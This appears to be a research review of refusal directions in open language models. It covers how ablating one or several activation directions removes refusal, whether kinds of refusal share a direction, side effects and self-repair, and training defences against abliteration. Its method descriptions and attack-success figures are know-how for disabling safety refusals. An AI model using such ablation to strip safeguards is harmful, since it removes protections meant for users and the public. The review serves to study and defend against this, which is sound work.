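The simplest missing experiment is a one-direction search with the map method. It would use the same candidates, validation prompts and judge as the larger searches, and the team would choose the number of directions before running the test. To separate the effect of the number of directions from the effect of the form of the edit, the experiment should also use the same formula, joint projection at full strength, to remove one direction and to remove several.

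Researchers should then compare both edits with the removal of random directions from the high-variance part of activation space. They could also vary the strength of each edit, plot attack success against the damage to full answers and to other abilities, and compare one direction with several at equal damage. If the advantage of several directions disappeared at equal damage, the extra directions would have helped only by making the edit larger. Repeating each search with several seeds would show whether any remaining gap exceeds the variation between runs.

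The test prompts should come from more than one source. In one of Young's model families, the direction-based edits left more refusal in the newer model than in the older one on requests for malicious code, but less on the public benchmarks. People should also label some of the answers on which the judges disagree. Young calculates that 100 such labels for each pair of models would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 6 percentage points.

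## Do different directions stand for different things?

The claim that refusal has several directions can mean at least three things. The directions may be interchangeable, so removing any one of them stops refusal. They may be backups for one another, so refusal stops only when a researcher removes all of them. Or they may be specialised, for example with one direction for dangerous requests and another for requests the model can't carry out.

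Suppose a model has two directions, a and b, and normally refuses two kinds of request. The three possibilities predict different results:

| If the directions are | Ablating a | Ablating b | Ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | Both kinds answered | Both kinds answered | Both kinds answered |
| Backups | Both kinds refused | Both kinds refused | Both kinds answered |
| Specialised | Only the first kind answered | Only the second kind answered | Both kinds answered |

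Interchangeable directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. They could be two steps in one process, such as detecting harm and then declining, where breaking either step stops the process. They could also be two estimates of the same trigger, as in the earlier example of a concept cone. Directions are backups for each other only if they belong to parallel routes that can each cause refusal alone.

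Winninger found that attack success on Qwen3 8B rose steeply as more directions were removed, which is evidence against the directions being interchangeable in that model. But the success rate is an average over all requests, and it could rise this way whether the directions act as backups for one another or each handle a different kind of request. Distinguishing these possibilities requires measuring the success rate separately for each kind of request.

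### Eleven kinds of refusal

A team at the Qatar Computing Research Institute made such counts in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which studies 11 kinds of request that a model should not simply carry out. Six concern safety or professional boundaries, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified advice. Two concern the model's limits: requests for something it can't produce, and questions that treat it as a person. Two cover requests too incomplete or too indeterminate to answer. The last is labelled "over-refusal", but according to the paper's appendix, its direction contrasts unsafe prompts with harmless ones, so it belongs with the safety directions.

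For each kind, the team computed a difference in means from 32 refused prompts and 32 harmless ones that the model answered. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, all from 2023 or 2024. Repeated samples of the same kind gave almost the same direction, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.97.

Directions for different kinds were much less alike. The paper describes similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. In Gemma, similarity across the 55 pairs ranges from −0.06 to 0.92, with a median of 0.57. It averages 0.71 among the seven safety-related directions, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups.

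A similarity near 0.5 is weak evidence that two kinds of refusal have anything in common. Ten of the 11 directions start from the average for the same pool of harmless prompts, which by itself makes them similar. If the averages for two kinds of refused prompt and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, the similarity is exactly 0.5.

A low similarity also doesn't prove that the refusals work differently, because the prompts may differ in other ways. The team sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas and found that every kind covers many of them. Subject matter is therefore unlikely to explain all the differences, but the mix of subjects still varies from kind to kind and affects each kind's average.

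### Adding any direction has a similar effect

The team next added each direction while the models answered 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The team chose the prompts so that the unedited model refused 50% of each group. At high strength, almost every direction made the models refuse nearly everything. In Gemma, refusal rose to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless ones. The team concludes that the directions all act like one control knob, which increases both refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal.

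When rates are near 100%, though, differences between directions are hard to see. At an intermediate strength in Gemma, every direction gave at least 94% refusal on harmful prompts, while over-refusal ranged from 47% for the incomplete-request direction to 100% for several safety directions. These figures come from an appendix table that doesn't fully match the main results, because it gives over-refusal of 20% to 29% at the weakest strength, although the rate on this test set should start at 50%.

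The incomplete-request direction was also an exception in the other models. In Qwen, adding it left refusal at 50% on harmful prompts and 47% on harmless ones, so it had no clear effect. In Llama, the rates reached only 65% and 70%.

Two directions can also produce the same refusal rate but different replies, because the judge model tends to count a request for clarification as a refusal. The team therefore used another language model to sort the replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction by the reason they gave. The table shows the most common reason for each direction and the share of replies that gave it.

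| Direction added | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | Model's limits, 100% | Harm, 48% | Harm, 64% |
| Unsupported request | Model's limits, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Model's limits, 84% |
| Indeterminate request | Model's limits, 92% | Harm, 48% | Model's limits, 80% |
| Incomplete request | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
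| Seven safety-related kinds | Harm, 56–100% | Harm, 68–92% | Harm, 96–100% |

In Gemma, the direction largely determined the reason the replies gave, even though all the test prompts were harmful. The effect was weaker in Llama, where replies often cited harm regardless of the direction.

To test whether the reason the model gave for refusing depended only on the subject of the prompts, the team rewrote the prompts behind some directions to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities and added the resulting direction to Gemma, replies citing the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites toward safety raised replies citing harm from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance, and the remaining two had no effect. The starting figures come from the unedited model, but isolating the effect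 of the rewriting would have required comparing each new direction with the original one.

### Removing a direction does not

Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. The team ablated one direction derived from safety prompts and tested 47 requests of each kind, all of which the unedited Gemma had refused. The table shows the percentage each model refused after ablation.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
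|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Unsupported | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Indeterminate | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| Seven safety-related kinds | 0–15 | 2–43 | 0–17 |

The paper puts the refusal rate that remained on non-safety requests at roughly 30% to 50%. In Gemma, which refused every request at first, removing one direction stopped more than half the refusals of every kind, but it stopped a larger share of the safety refusals. The drops in Llama and Qwen are harder to judge because the team chose the requests based on Gemma's behaviour, and the other two models may have answered some of them even before the removal.

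This looks like partial specialisation, but some of the remaining replies may not depend on a refusal mechanism. Ablation cannot supply the information missing from an incomplete request, and if the edited model asks for it, the judge may still count its reply as a refusal.

Ablating Gemma's direction for one kind of refusal did little to stop refusals of that kind, although specialisation also predicts that it should. In a larger test with 227 refused requests, none of the four non-safety directions stopped more than 5% of the non-safety refusals. Among the seven safety-related directions, the one for help with crimes stopped 18% of safety refusals, and the others stopped less than 3%. Adding Gemma's single-kind directions could thus cause refusal, but ablating them hardly removed it. Wollschläger and colleagues had seen a milder version of this with a direction trained only to induce refusal.

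According to the paper's main table, a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds did much better, stopping 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. However, the appendix gives the same figures for other sets of prompts. The Gemma and Llama figures match those for the best of five samples of short questions that the model had clearly refused, and the Qwen figure matches that for a set of 32 prompts from a single safety dataset. The next table shows the percentage of refusals that each type of direction stopped.

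| Prompts behind the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind (median of 11 directions) | 1.3 | 19.5 | 6.5 |
| Equal numbers of all 11 kinds (average of five samples) | 45.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| Short, clearly refused questions (average of five samples) | 78.9 | 65.5 | 51.4 |
| Selected prompts from one safety dataset | 75.8 | 60.5 | 87.1 |

The Llama column probably overstates the effect of ablation, since its test set, according to the caption, consists of requests that a Qwen model had refused. Even so, ablating one direction can clearly remove most refusals. Prompts from one safety dataset worked better than an equal mix of the kinds in all three models, so the method's success doesn't depend on mixing them equally.

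The breadth of the effect varied by model. In Gemma, removing the direction found with the safety dataset stopped 96% of safety refusals but only 25% of other refusals. In Qwen, removing it stopped 92% of safety refusals and 76% of the others, so a single direction comes close to controlling every kind of refusal in that model.

### Shared and specific features

The Qatar team used sparse autoencoders to find out what the directions have in common. They scored each learned feature by taking the share of refused prompts on which it was active and subtracting the corresponding share for harmless prompts that the model answered. A feature active on 80% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered harmless ones would score 0.7.

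For each kind of request, they then averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features and added the result to the activations. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of harmless ones. Random features had a much weaker effect. A sum of the top features, weighted by how active they were, had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the matching difference-in-means direction. A small number of features can therefore account for much of what the averaged directions do.

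The team measured the overlap between kinds by listing the 1,000 highest-scoring of Gemma's 16,384 features for each kind. At each of three depths in the model, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. The team calls these features a shared core and describes the rest as a tail of features for particular styles or subjects.

That core may be much smaller than it looks. A sparse autoencoder uses only a few features for each activation, so many of the 1,000 may never have been active on any of the prompts. These features all score zero, and a program that breaks ties in a fixed order would put the same ones on every list. Counting only features with clearly positive scores would fix this.

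The meaning of the shared features is also uncertain. The team asked GPT-4 to label the leading ones from the prompts that activated them most. It labeled some shared features as being about requests for harmful content and others as being about demands for impossible knowledge, while features tied to one kind of request had labels about tasks such as transcribing audio. But the labels changed with the prompts. GPT-4 gave one feature a label about publicly harmful messages when it saw prompts from the combined data, and a label about unsupported media when it saw only requests beyond the model's abilities. The feature may respond to something these requests have in common, or it may have two unrelated meanings.

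*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also cites two related results. Yeo and colleagues (2025) found separate sets of features for harm and refusal. Prakash and colleagues (2026) found refusal features that stay inactive until a researcher suppresses earlier ones. Those inactive features would be backups in the sense used above.

### Directions that safety training adds

Another way to look for separate directions is to compare a model before and after safety training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model that already refused plainly harmful requests, further training on disguised ones. At each layer, they then looked for the matrix W and the constant vector b that best predict the new activations from the old:

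x_after ≈ W x_before + b

W − I, where I is the identity matrix, describes how the change depends on the original activation. Singular value decomposition splits W − I into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the change each one explains. The method returns perpendicular directions for any matrix, so the right angles between them are not evidence about the model.

The team calls the top-ranked direction at each layer the dominant direction. In later layers, it predicted refusal about as well as a probe did. The best of the first 100 directions also predicted refusal well, although all of them were nearly perpendicular to the probe. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even though picking the best of 100 makes chance matches more likely, because the same search failed among directions extracted from the activations themselves instead of from the change.

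Pan and colleagues traced several directions back to the words in an example prompt that contributed to them. The dominant direction depended mostly on words for the harmful subject, while smaller ones depended on words that mark a request as fiction or assign the model a role. They also estimated how much each direction contributed to the dominant direction in a later layer. The dominant direction in the earlier layer scored 0.52, and three smaller ones scored about 0.1 in magnitude, one of them negative.

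Removing the dominant direction eliminated the refusals that the training had added. Removing one of the smaller directions stopped refusals of a single family of disguised requests and left other refusals largely intact, as expected if that direction is specialised. Neither edit did much general damage. Perplexity on ordinary text was 6.59 after training, 7.04 with the dominant direction removed and 7.32 with the smaller one removed, compared with 7.10 for the original model.

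The team also removed most of the smaller directions and left the dominant one in place. Refusal fell, even though the harmful prompts' components along the dominant direction moved away from those of harmless prompts. Refusal may have fallen because the edit pushed the activations outside their usual range, but the study reports no control with random directions that could test this.

The training method also limits what the removals show about refusal. The team removed directions from a model it had trained to output the label "safe" or "unsafe" instead of an ordinary refusal, so the dominant direction may belong to a newly trained classifier. The training data came from a handful of methods for disguising requests, and the model could have learned to recognise each method's typical wording. It may plausibly have specialised directions for such wording, but that wouldn't imply that ordinary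 refusals of requests about violence and fraud have separate directions.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A direction may also correspond to a step in the process rather than to a kind of request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for such steps in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They examined the last token of the user's request and the last token before the reply. Only the markers that the chat format adds come between the two.

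Most harmful requests get refused and most harmless ones answered, so ordinary contrast sets can't separate harm from refusal. The team therefore also collected harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. For each activation x, they computed

score = cos(x, μ_refused harmful) − cos(x, μ_accepted harmless)

where each μ is the average activation of the group named. A positive score means that x is more similar to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests mostly had positive scores and refused harmless ones negative scores, so the activations grouped by harm. At the last token before the reply, the signs were reversed, so they grouped by whether the model refused.

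Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference-in-means direction at each position. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests could cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at best, and adding the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

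The best evidence that the directions represent different things comes from a task in which they have different effects. The team followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, where the correct reply was "No", adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

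The harmfulness direction produced refusals in the ordinary task and affirmative replies in this one, so a push toward negative words alone can't explain its effects. Such a push could explain much of what the refusal direction does, and the team interprets that direction as a surface signal. Arditi and colleagues' Gemma model called yoga dangerous after they added a refusal direction, but this may not show that the direction represents harm, because a model that has started to refuse may produce a reason to match, whatever its activations represent.

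The separation is weaker for harmful requests that the models accept. The team turned the harmfulness score into a classifier, which correctly identified 94% of these requests in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. For harmless requests that the models refused, it was correct 100%, 79% and 92% of the time, respectively. When the models refuse a harmless request, their activations therefore usually still mark it as harmless, but there is good evidence only in Llama 2 that they accept requests marked as harmful.

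How far refusal looks like one thing at the end of the prompt depends on which mistaken refusals one examines. In Gemma, the Qatar team found a direction by comparing harmless requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. This direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual one, which comes from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. If the usual direction represented refusal alone, one would expect the two to be similar. When the team used 23 refused harmless prompts from the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues had used, the similarity rose to 0.53.

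Harmfulness directions also varied more between types of risk than refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for requests involving hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with the harmfulness directions for other types of risk, while the corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. This would fit a process in which several representations of harm feed into a more uniform decision to refuse. If the model first detects harm and then refuses, ablating the direction for either step should stop refusal, so the two directions would look interchangeable despite their different roles.

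### One trigger can have several directions

A single direction can control whether a model refuses even when the model represents refusal in more than one dimension. Suppose an activation has three entries, and the model refuses exactly when the first exceeds 0.5. The other two affect only the wording of a refusal. The second leads the model to cite harm, and the third leads it to cite its own limits. The average activation is (2, 2, 0) for dangerous requests, (2, 0, 2) for unsupported requests, and (0, 0, 0) for harmless ones.

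The difference-in-means directions are (0.71, 0.71, 0) for dangerous requests and (0.71, 0, 0.71) for unsupported ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either direction, multiplied by two, to a harmless request raises the first entry to 1.4, so the model refuses, but the reason it gives depends on which direction was added. An equal mixture of the two kinds of request gives a third direction, (0.82, 0.41, 0.41).

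| Direction ablated | Dangerous request | Unsupported request |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2, 0), refused | (2, 0, 2), refused |
| Danger | (0, 0, 0), answered | (1, −1, 2), refused |
| Unsupported | (1, 2, −1), refused | (0, 0, 0), answered |
| Mixture | (0, 1, −1), answered | (0, −1, 1), answered |

The two single-kind directions look specialised, although the model has only one trigger. Each direction combines the trigger with wording specific to its kind, so ablating it removes the trigger completely from requests of that kind but only halves it in requests of the other kind. In the mixture direction, the differences in wording partly cancel, and ablating it removes the trigger completely from both kinds. If the threshold were 1.5 instead of 0.5, ablating any of the three directions would stop both kinds of refusal, and the directions would look interchangeable.

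This example reproduces much of what the Qatar team found: moderate similarity between directions, equal control when added, different reasons for refusing, and partial transfer under ablation. The team interprets its data similarly, as a shared core that controls refusal and further features that shape its form. For the safety refusals of these older models, treating control as one-dimensional is a good approximation, since one well-chosen direction stopped 96% of them in Gemma and 92% in Qwen.

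The one-dimensional reading does not explain why most of Gemma's single-kind directions failed even on their own kind of request, where the example predicts they should work best. It also doesn't easily explain why most of Gemma's non-safety refusals survived, unless those requests had no possible answer. In Qwen3 8B, removing more directions produced a large gain, which suggests either that there are several triggers or that the search missed the one that matters. Training a single direction on all 11 kinds of request, with unanswerable ones left out, would be a fairer test than ablating averages. If even that direction left one kind of refusal largely intact while another direction removed it, the case for separate triggers would be much stronger.

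## What else does removal change, and can a model compensate for it?

Ablating a direction weakens every other feature whose direction is not orthogonal to it. Suppose a refusal direction v and a useful direction u, both of length 1, have cosine similarity ρ. Removing v turns u into u − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²). If v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then ρ = 0.6 and ablation leaves (0, 0.8), so the useful feature keeps 80% of its length. A later layer that still projects onto the original u gets 1 − ρ², or 64%, of the original value.

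Removing a direction shortens a useful feature only slightly if the two overlap little. At a similarity of 0.1, the feature loses half a per cent of its length, while at 0.9 it loses more than half its length.

### Overlap adds up

Removing seven random directions from a space of 4,096 dimensions removes on average only 0.17% of a useful direction's squared length. Extracted directions may overlap more with useful ones, because most methods find them where prompts differ strongly, and information that the model needs for other tasks may well lie there too. If seven perpendicular directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a useful direction, removing one of them leaves 0.95 of its length, and removing all seven leaves √(1 − 7 × 0.09), or 0.61.

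Removing several directions that aren't perpendicular to each other can damage a useful direction more than their separate similarities to it suggest. Suppose r₁ = (0.98, 0.2) and r₂ = (0.98, −0.2), which are nearly parallel, and the useful direction is u = (0, 1). Their similarities to u are ±0.2, so ablating either one alone leaves u with 98% of its length. But together they span the plane, so projecting out both removes u completely. Directions from a self-organising map are often this similar to each other, so checking them one at a time could miss most of the loss.

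An oblique projection can delete v and leave u intact. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that any linear edit that does this must lengthen some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the similarity between u and v. This minimum is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6 and 2.3 when ρ is 0.9. If u and v lie on the same line, no linear edit can delete one and keep the other.

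### Deleted or hidden?

Samanta and colleagues tested that extreme case in a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They gave two features, A and B, opposite directions on the same axis, so removing B's direction also removed A's. Across 30 such networks, the average error in reconstructing A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0457. LEACE did only slightly better, with an error of 0.0440.

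The team could also suppress B in the output without changing the compressed numbers, by training only the output layer to stop producing it. A's error stayed at 0.0203. They measured detection of B as the probability that an input with B scores higher than one without it. This probability fell from 0.853 to 0.504, where 0.5 is chance, so B seemed to be gone.

The information about B was mostly hidden. The output layer replaces negative scores with zero, and training had pushed B's score below zero, although it still rose whenever B was present. In a larger set of 100 networks, restoring one constant in the output layer raised detection of B from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

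As a control, the team replaced the hidden score with its absolute value. This also made the output larger, but detection fell to 0.159 because inputs without B now scored higher than inputs with it. A test of whether a model can still recognise something must therefore include cases where that thing is absent. For the same reason, adding a refusal direction until the model refuses everything doesn't show that it can still recognise harm.

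When the team let the compressing part of the network train too, restoring the constant no longer raised detection above chance. The score of a linear probe on the four compressed numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, although more flexible classifiers still found traces of B. Training on the other 15 outputs alone could weaken B. A silent output therefore doesn't show whether the feature is intact, weakened or nearly gone.

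This network is far simpler than a language model, and the team imposed the opposite directions. But in networks trained without imposed directions, A and B still ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs, and in 116 of 240 when the data made them occur together as rarely as the set-up allowed. If language models learn similar arrangements, refusal may share an axis with features that rarely accompany it, and ablation would remove those features too.

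### Side effects on other behaviour

Arditi and colleagues compared three ways of stopping Llama 3 8B from refusing, and directional ablation raised its cross-entropy loss on general text the least. The loss was 2.348 before editing, 2.362 after ablation, 2.382 after fine-tuning on harmful answers, and 2.469 after subtracting the full difference in means. On the model's own answers to harmless instructions, fine-tuning raised the loss to 0.273, which was also a larger increase than ablation caused.

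Prediction loss can stay almost constant while particular behaviours change. Siu and colleagues looked for such changes with 18 datasets covering nine areas, including bias, hallucination, reasoning, moral judgement and social behaviour. They applied five editing methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each edit, they summarised the side effects as

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

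over the datasets outside the target area. Squaring makes improvements count the same as losses, and averaging can hide a large change in one place. If one dataset out of 16 changes by 0.76 and the rest stay the same, the entanglement is only 0.19.

In Siu and colleagues' results, scores for social behaviour, which includes flattery and pretending to be human, fell by up to 76%. Edits that removed refusal often lowered scores on commonsense morality, by up to 26%. Edits against hallucination shifted the models' political answers by up to 25% to the right in some cases and up to 28% to the left in others. These are the largest changes across methods and models, not typical ones, and Siu and colleagues make no claim about their causes. Reblitz-Richardson found that ablation hardly changed OLMo-3's moral judgements, which suggests that removing a direction does not always damage them.

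In Llama and Qwen, the two ablation methods closed more than half of the gap between the original model and one that never refuses. The three additive methods had a weaker effect, which makes it difficult to compare their side effects with those of ablation, because a method may look harmless only because it barely changes refusal.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of each edit and plots side effects against success. It compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Its 15 measures cover fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, bias and refusal, as well as how the methods depend on language and training data. In both models, no method that edits activations expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. In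 the larger model, one learned edit raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures.

Stronger edits were generally more successful but had more side effects. The edits often still worked on prompts in languages other than English, but fluency and relevance suffered more. None of the 23 methods is directional ablation, so these results don't show how it compares with them. They do suggest that testing an edit at only one strength and on one type of prompt can be misleading about the damage it causes.

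Removing refusal can also change how models behave on tasks they had not refused. Young cites Fafuła (2026), who found that models made more optimistic decisions on one such task after the removal. Young also cites David and Gervais (2026), who found that removing one direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, so the model became more willing to answer but not much more capable.

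Removing a direction can also change how a model declines a request. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) sorts the replies of Gemma 2 9B into formal refusals, deflections that change the subject or the framing, and everything else. One ablation reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75% of replies, but another 15% became deflections, which keyword matching may not count as refusals.

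### How self-repair can hide a direction's role

The change in behaviour after an ablation can also understate what the ablated component does in the unedited model, because later layers can partly compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues found this effect, called self-repair, in a language model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which Young cites.

Suppose a model refuses when a score exceeds 1.5. An early layer contributes 3 to the score along a direction v. A later layer contributes nothing while v is present, but adds 2 along another direction w when v is missing.

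| Ablated | From v | From w | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refused |
| v | 0 | 2 | 2 | Refused |
| w | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refused |
| v and w | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answered |

A researcher who ablates only v sees no change in behaviour and may conclude that v is unimportant, although it supplied the whole score in the unedited model. The researcher can measure v's contribution by ablating it while holding the later layer's output at its original value. The score then falls from 3 to 0.

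Ablating v at every layer prevents later layers from writing it back, but they can still compensate along w. A little compensation may also occur without any backup component, because transformers usually rescale an activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. Deleting the part of the activation along v therefore makes the rest slightly larger after rescaling.

Self-repair is another reason why removing several directions might work better than removing one. The normally inactive refusal features that Prakash and colleagues found behave like w in the example. Winninger's later kernel directions are less like w. As expected from the example, removing them without the first one had much less effect. But adding w to a harmless request would cause a refusal in the example, while adding most of Winninger's later directions to Qwen3 8B did not.

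Self-repair could make one model keep more refusal than another after the same edit, even if both represent refusal in the same small number of dimensions. Young raises this possibility but did not measure self-repair. The amount of refusal left after an ablation is therefore a poor guide to how many refusal directions the original model had.

### Training refusal to survive ablation

Developers can also train a model to compensate. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) started from the observation that prompts designed to defeat refusal shift activations away from the refusal direction. They tested four types of these prompts on three models and found that the prompts became far less effective when they reset the activations' component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests.

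Their training method imitates this shift. Every four training steps, it computes a new difference in mean activations between 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests at each layer. In some training passes, it removes this difference from the activations for harmful requests while training the model to refuse them, so the model has to learn to refuse without the signal it normally relies on most. It leaves the activations for harmless requests unedited and trains the model to answer them helpfully.

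Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, change the refusals a model is trained on instead of editing its activations. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction, so they fine-tuned models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with longer replies that give a neutral overview of the topic, refuse, and then explain why. They also included 5,711 ordinary prompts with helpful answers, which were meant to preserve general abilities.

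*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a third method, which ablates one fixed refusal direction at random layers and tokens during fine-tuning. The method also trains the model to return to a refusal after a reply has started badly. In the paper's chosen setting, each layer and each token has a 0.5 probability of being selected, so ablation affects about a quarter of layer-token pairs.

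The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer after ablation, in the ordinary model and the specially trained one. For the longer refusals, the figures are 100 minus the reported refusal score, which comes from a judge that classifies replies as safe or unsafe.

| Training | Model | Ordinary, ablated | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal difference removed (Yu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 10.4 |
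| | Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 21.1 |
| | Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 18.8 |
| Longer refusals (Abu Shairah and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | 79.3 | 7.3 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 84.9 | 9.1 |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 86.4 | 3.3 |
| Random ablation (Xie and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 0.2 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 90.4 | 36.9 |
| | Gemma 7B | 78.9 | 0.0 |

All three methods greatly protected models from 2023 and 2024. The measured protection seems to depend on the test set-up, since the same ordinary Llama 3 8B had a rate of 53.3% in one test and 92.5% in another.

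Yu and colleagues' most useful control was fine-tuning on the same data without removing anything. After this training, ablation still succeeded on 50.8% of requests in Llama 3 8B, 70.0% in Mistral and 44.2% in Gemma. Additional refusal training therefore explains much of the gain in Gemma but almost none in Llama. General knowledge scores stayed within one point of the originals. Mistral answered fewer harmless requests that sound risky (88.4%, down from 92.4%), but it also answered fewer of them after the control training.

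The main comparison for longer refusals does not include a model trained on the same requests with short refusals, so it does not show whether the length and structure of the replies matter. The safety judge may also count incoherent replies as safe. In the trained Llama 2, ablation reduced the share of coherent replies from 100% to 89.1% and the knowledge score from 46.4% to 41.8%. In the smallest Qwen model, ablation nearly doubled perplexity, from 26.7 to 49.5. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from damage to the model, although most replies remained coherent.

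Models refuse more harmless requests as the probability of random ablation rises. In Llama 3 8B, at a probability of 0.3, ablation still succeeded on 73.5% of harmful requests, and the model refused 23.5% of a set of harmless ones. At 0.5, the figures were 3.3% and 28.5%. (The paper's main results give 0.2% instead of 3.3% for this setting.) At 1, ablation never succeeded, but the model refused 49.5% of the harmless requests. The sharp drop in ablation's success between 0.3 and 0.5 is less surprising given that the share of edited combinations rises from 9% to 25%.

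Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to hide the refusal direction by editing weights, rather than training the model to refuse without it. After ablation, refusal was 2.16 points higher than in the unprotected model for Llama 3 8B and 14.70 points higher for Gemma 2 9B, but Gemma lost more of its other abilities than Llama did. These gains are much smaller than those from training.

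### More directions or different ones?

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over several dimensions. Their evidence is how much ablation reduces the distance between the average final activations for harmful and harmless prompts. In the smallest Qwen model, the reduction was 37.8% before the special training and 13.4% after it. The ablated direction therefore accounts for less of the difference than before, but these figures don't show how many other directions account for the rest.

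Another explanation is the timing of the refusal. The trained models give a neutral overview before refusing, but the researchers looked for the direction at the end of the prompt. A single direction might still control refusal at the point in the reply where the model decides to refuse. Extracting a direction there would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Results from Xie and colleagues suggest that refusal in Llama 2 7B partly moved to a different direction after training. Ablating the original model's refusal direction never stopped the trained model from refusing, but ablating a single direction newly computed from the trained model did so on 36.9% of requests.

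Llama 3 8B showed no such weakness. On this model, Xie and colleagues also tested directions found by gradient training, including representationally independent ones, and no test succeeded on more than 1.3% of requests. They say the tests differ only in how the direction is constructed, so each test apparently removed one direction. The tests don't show what removing several directions together would do.

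The same team found that recomputing the direction during training made the training unstable, and ablation still succeeded on 75.8% of requests. Yu and colleagues also recomputed the direction, every four steps, but got good protection against ablation. The two methods differ in too many other ways to tell why the results differed. After ablation, the Llama model that Yu and colleagues trained still began its replies in a friendly, compliant way but then refused. Apparently the old direction still influenced the opening, while something else produced the refusal.

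Refusal can also move between layers. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts designed to defeat its refusals. According to Young, this training moved refusal to an earlier layer in a 7B model but kept it low-dimensional. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for other purposes can also shift the layer and token where researchers find the refusal direction. In a Llama 2 model trained on medical data, the layer had changed, but the best way to strengthen refusal was still to add the original model's direction, now at the new layer.

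Refusal also appeared more distributed in Llama 2 7B after training that disturbs the model's internal activations than after ordinary safety training, according to the online summary of *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* by Abbas, Petrova and colleagues. But this may not give much protection against ablation. In Llama 3 8B, the same type of training reduced the success of ablation only from 53.3% to 45.0% in tests by Yu and colleagues, and from 92.5% to 91.0% in tests by Xie and colleagues.

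*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tests the idea more directly by varying how refusals begin. It measures stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. Three equal values give a stable rank of 3. In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, repetitive openings were associated with training updates concentrated in few dimensions, while more varied openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to ablate. This is the clearest evidence that training can spread refusal over more directions, but it comes from one small model.
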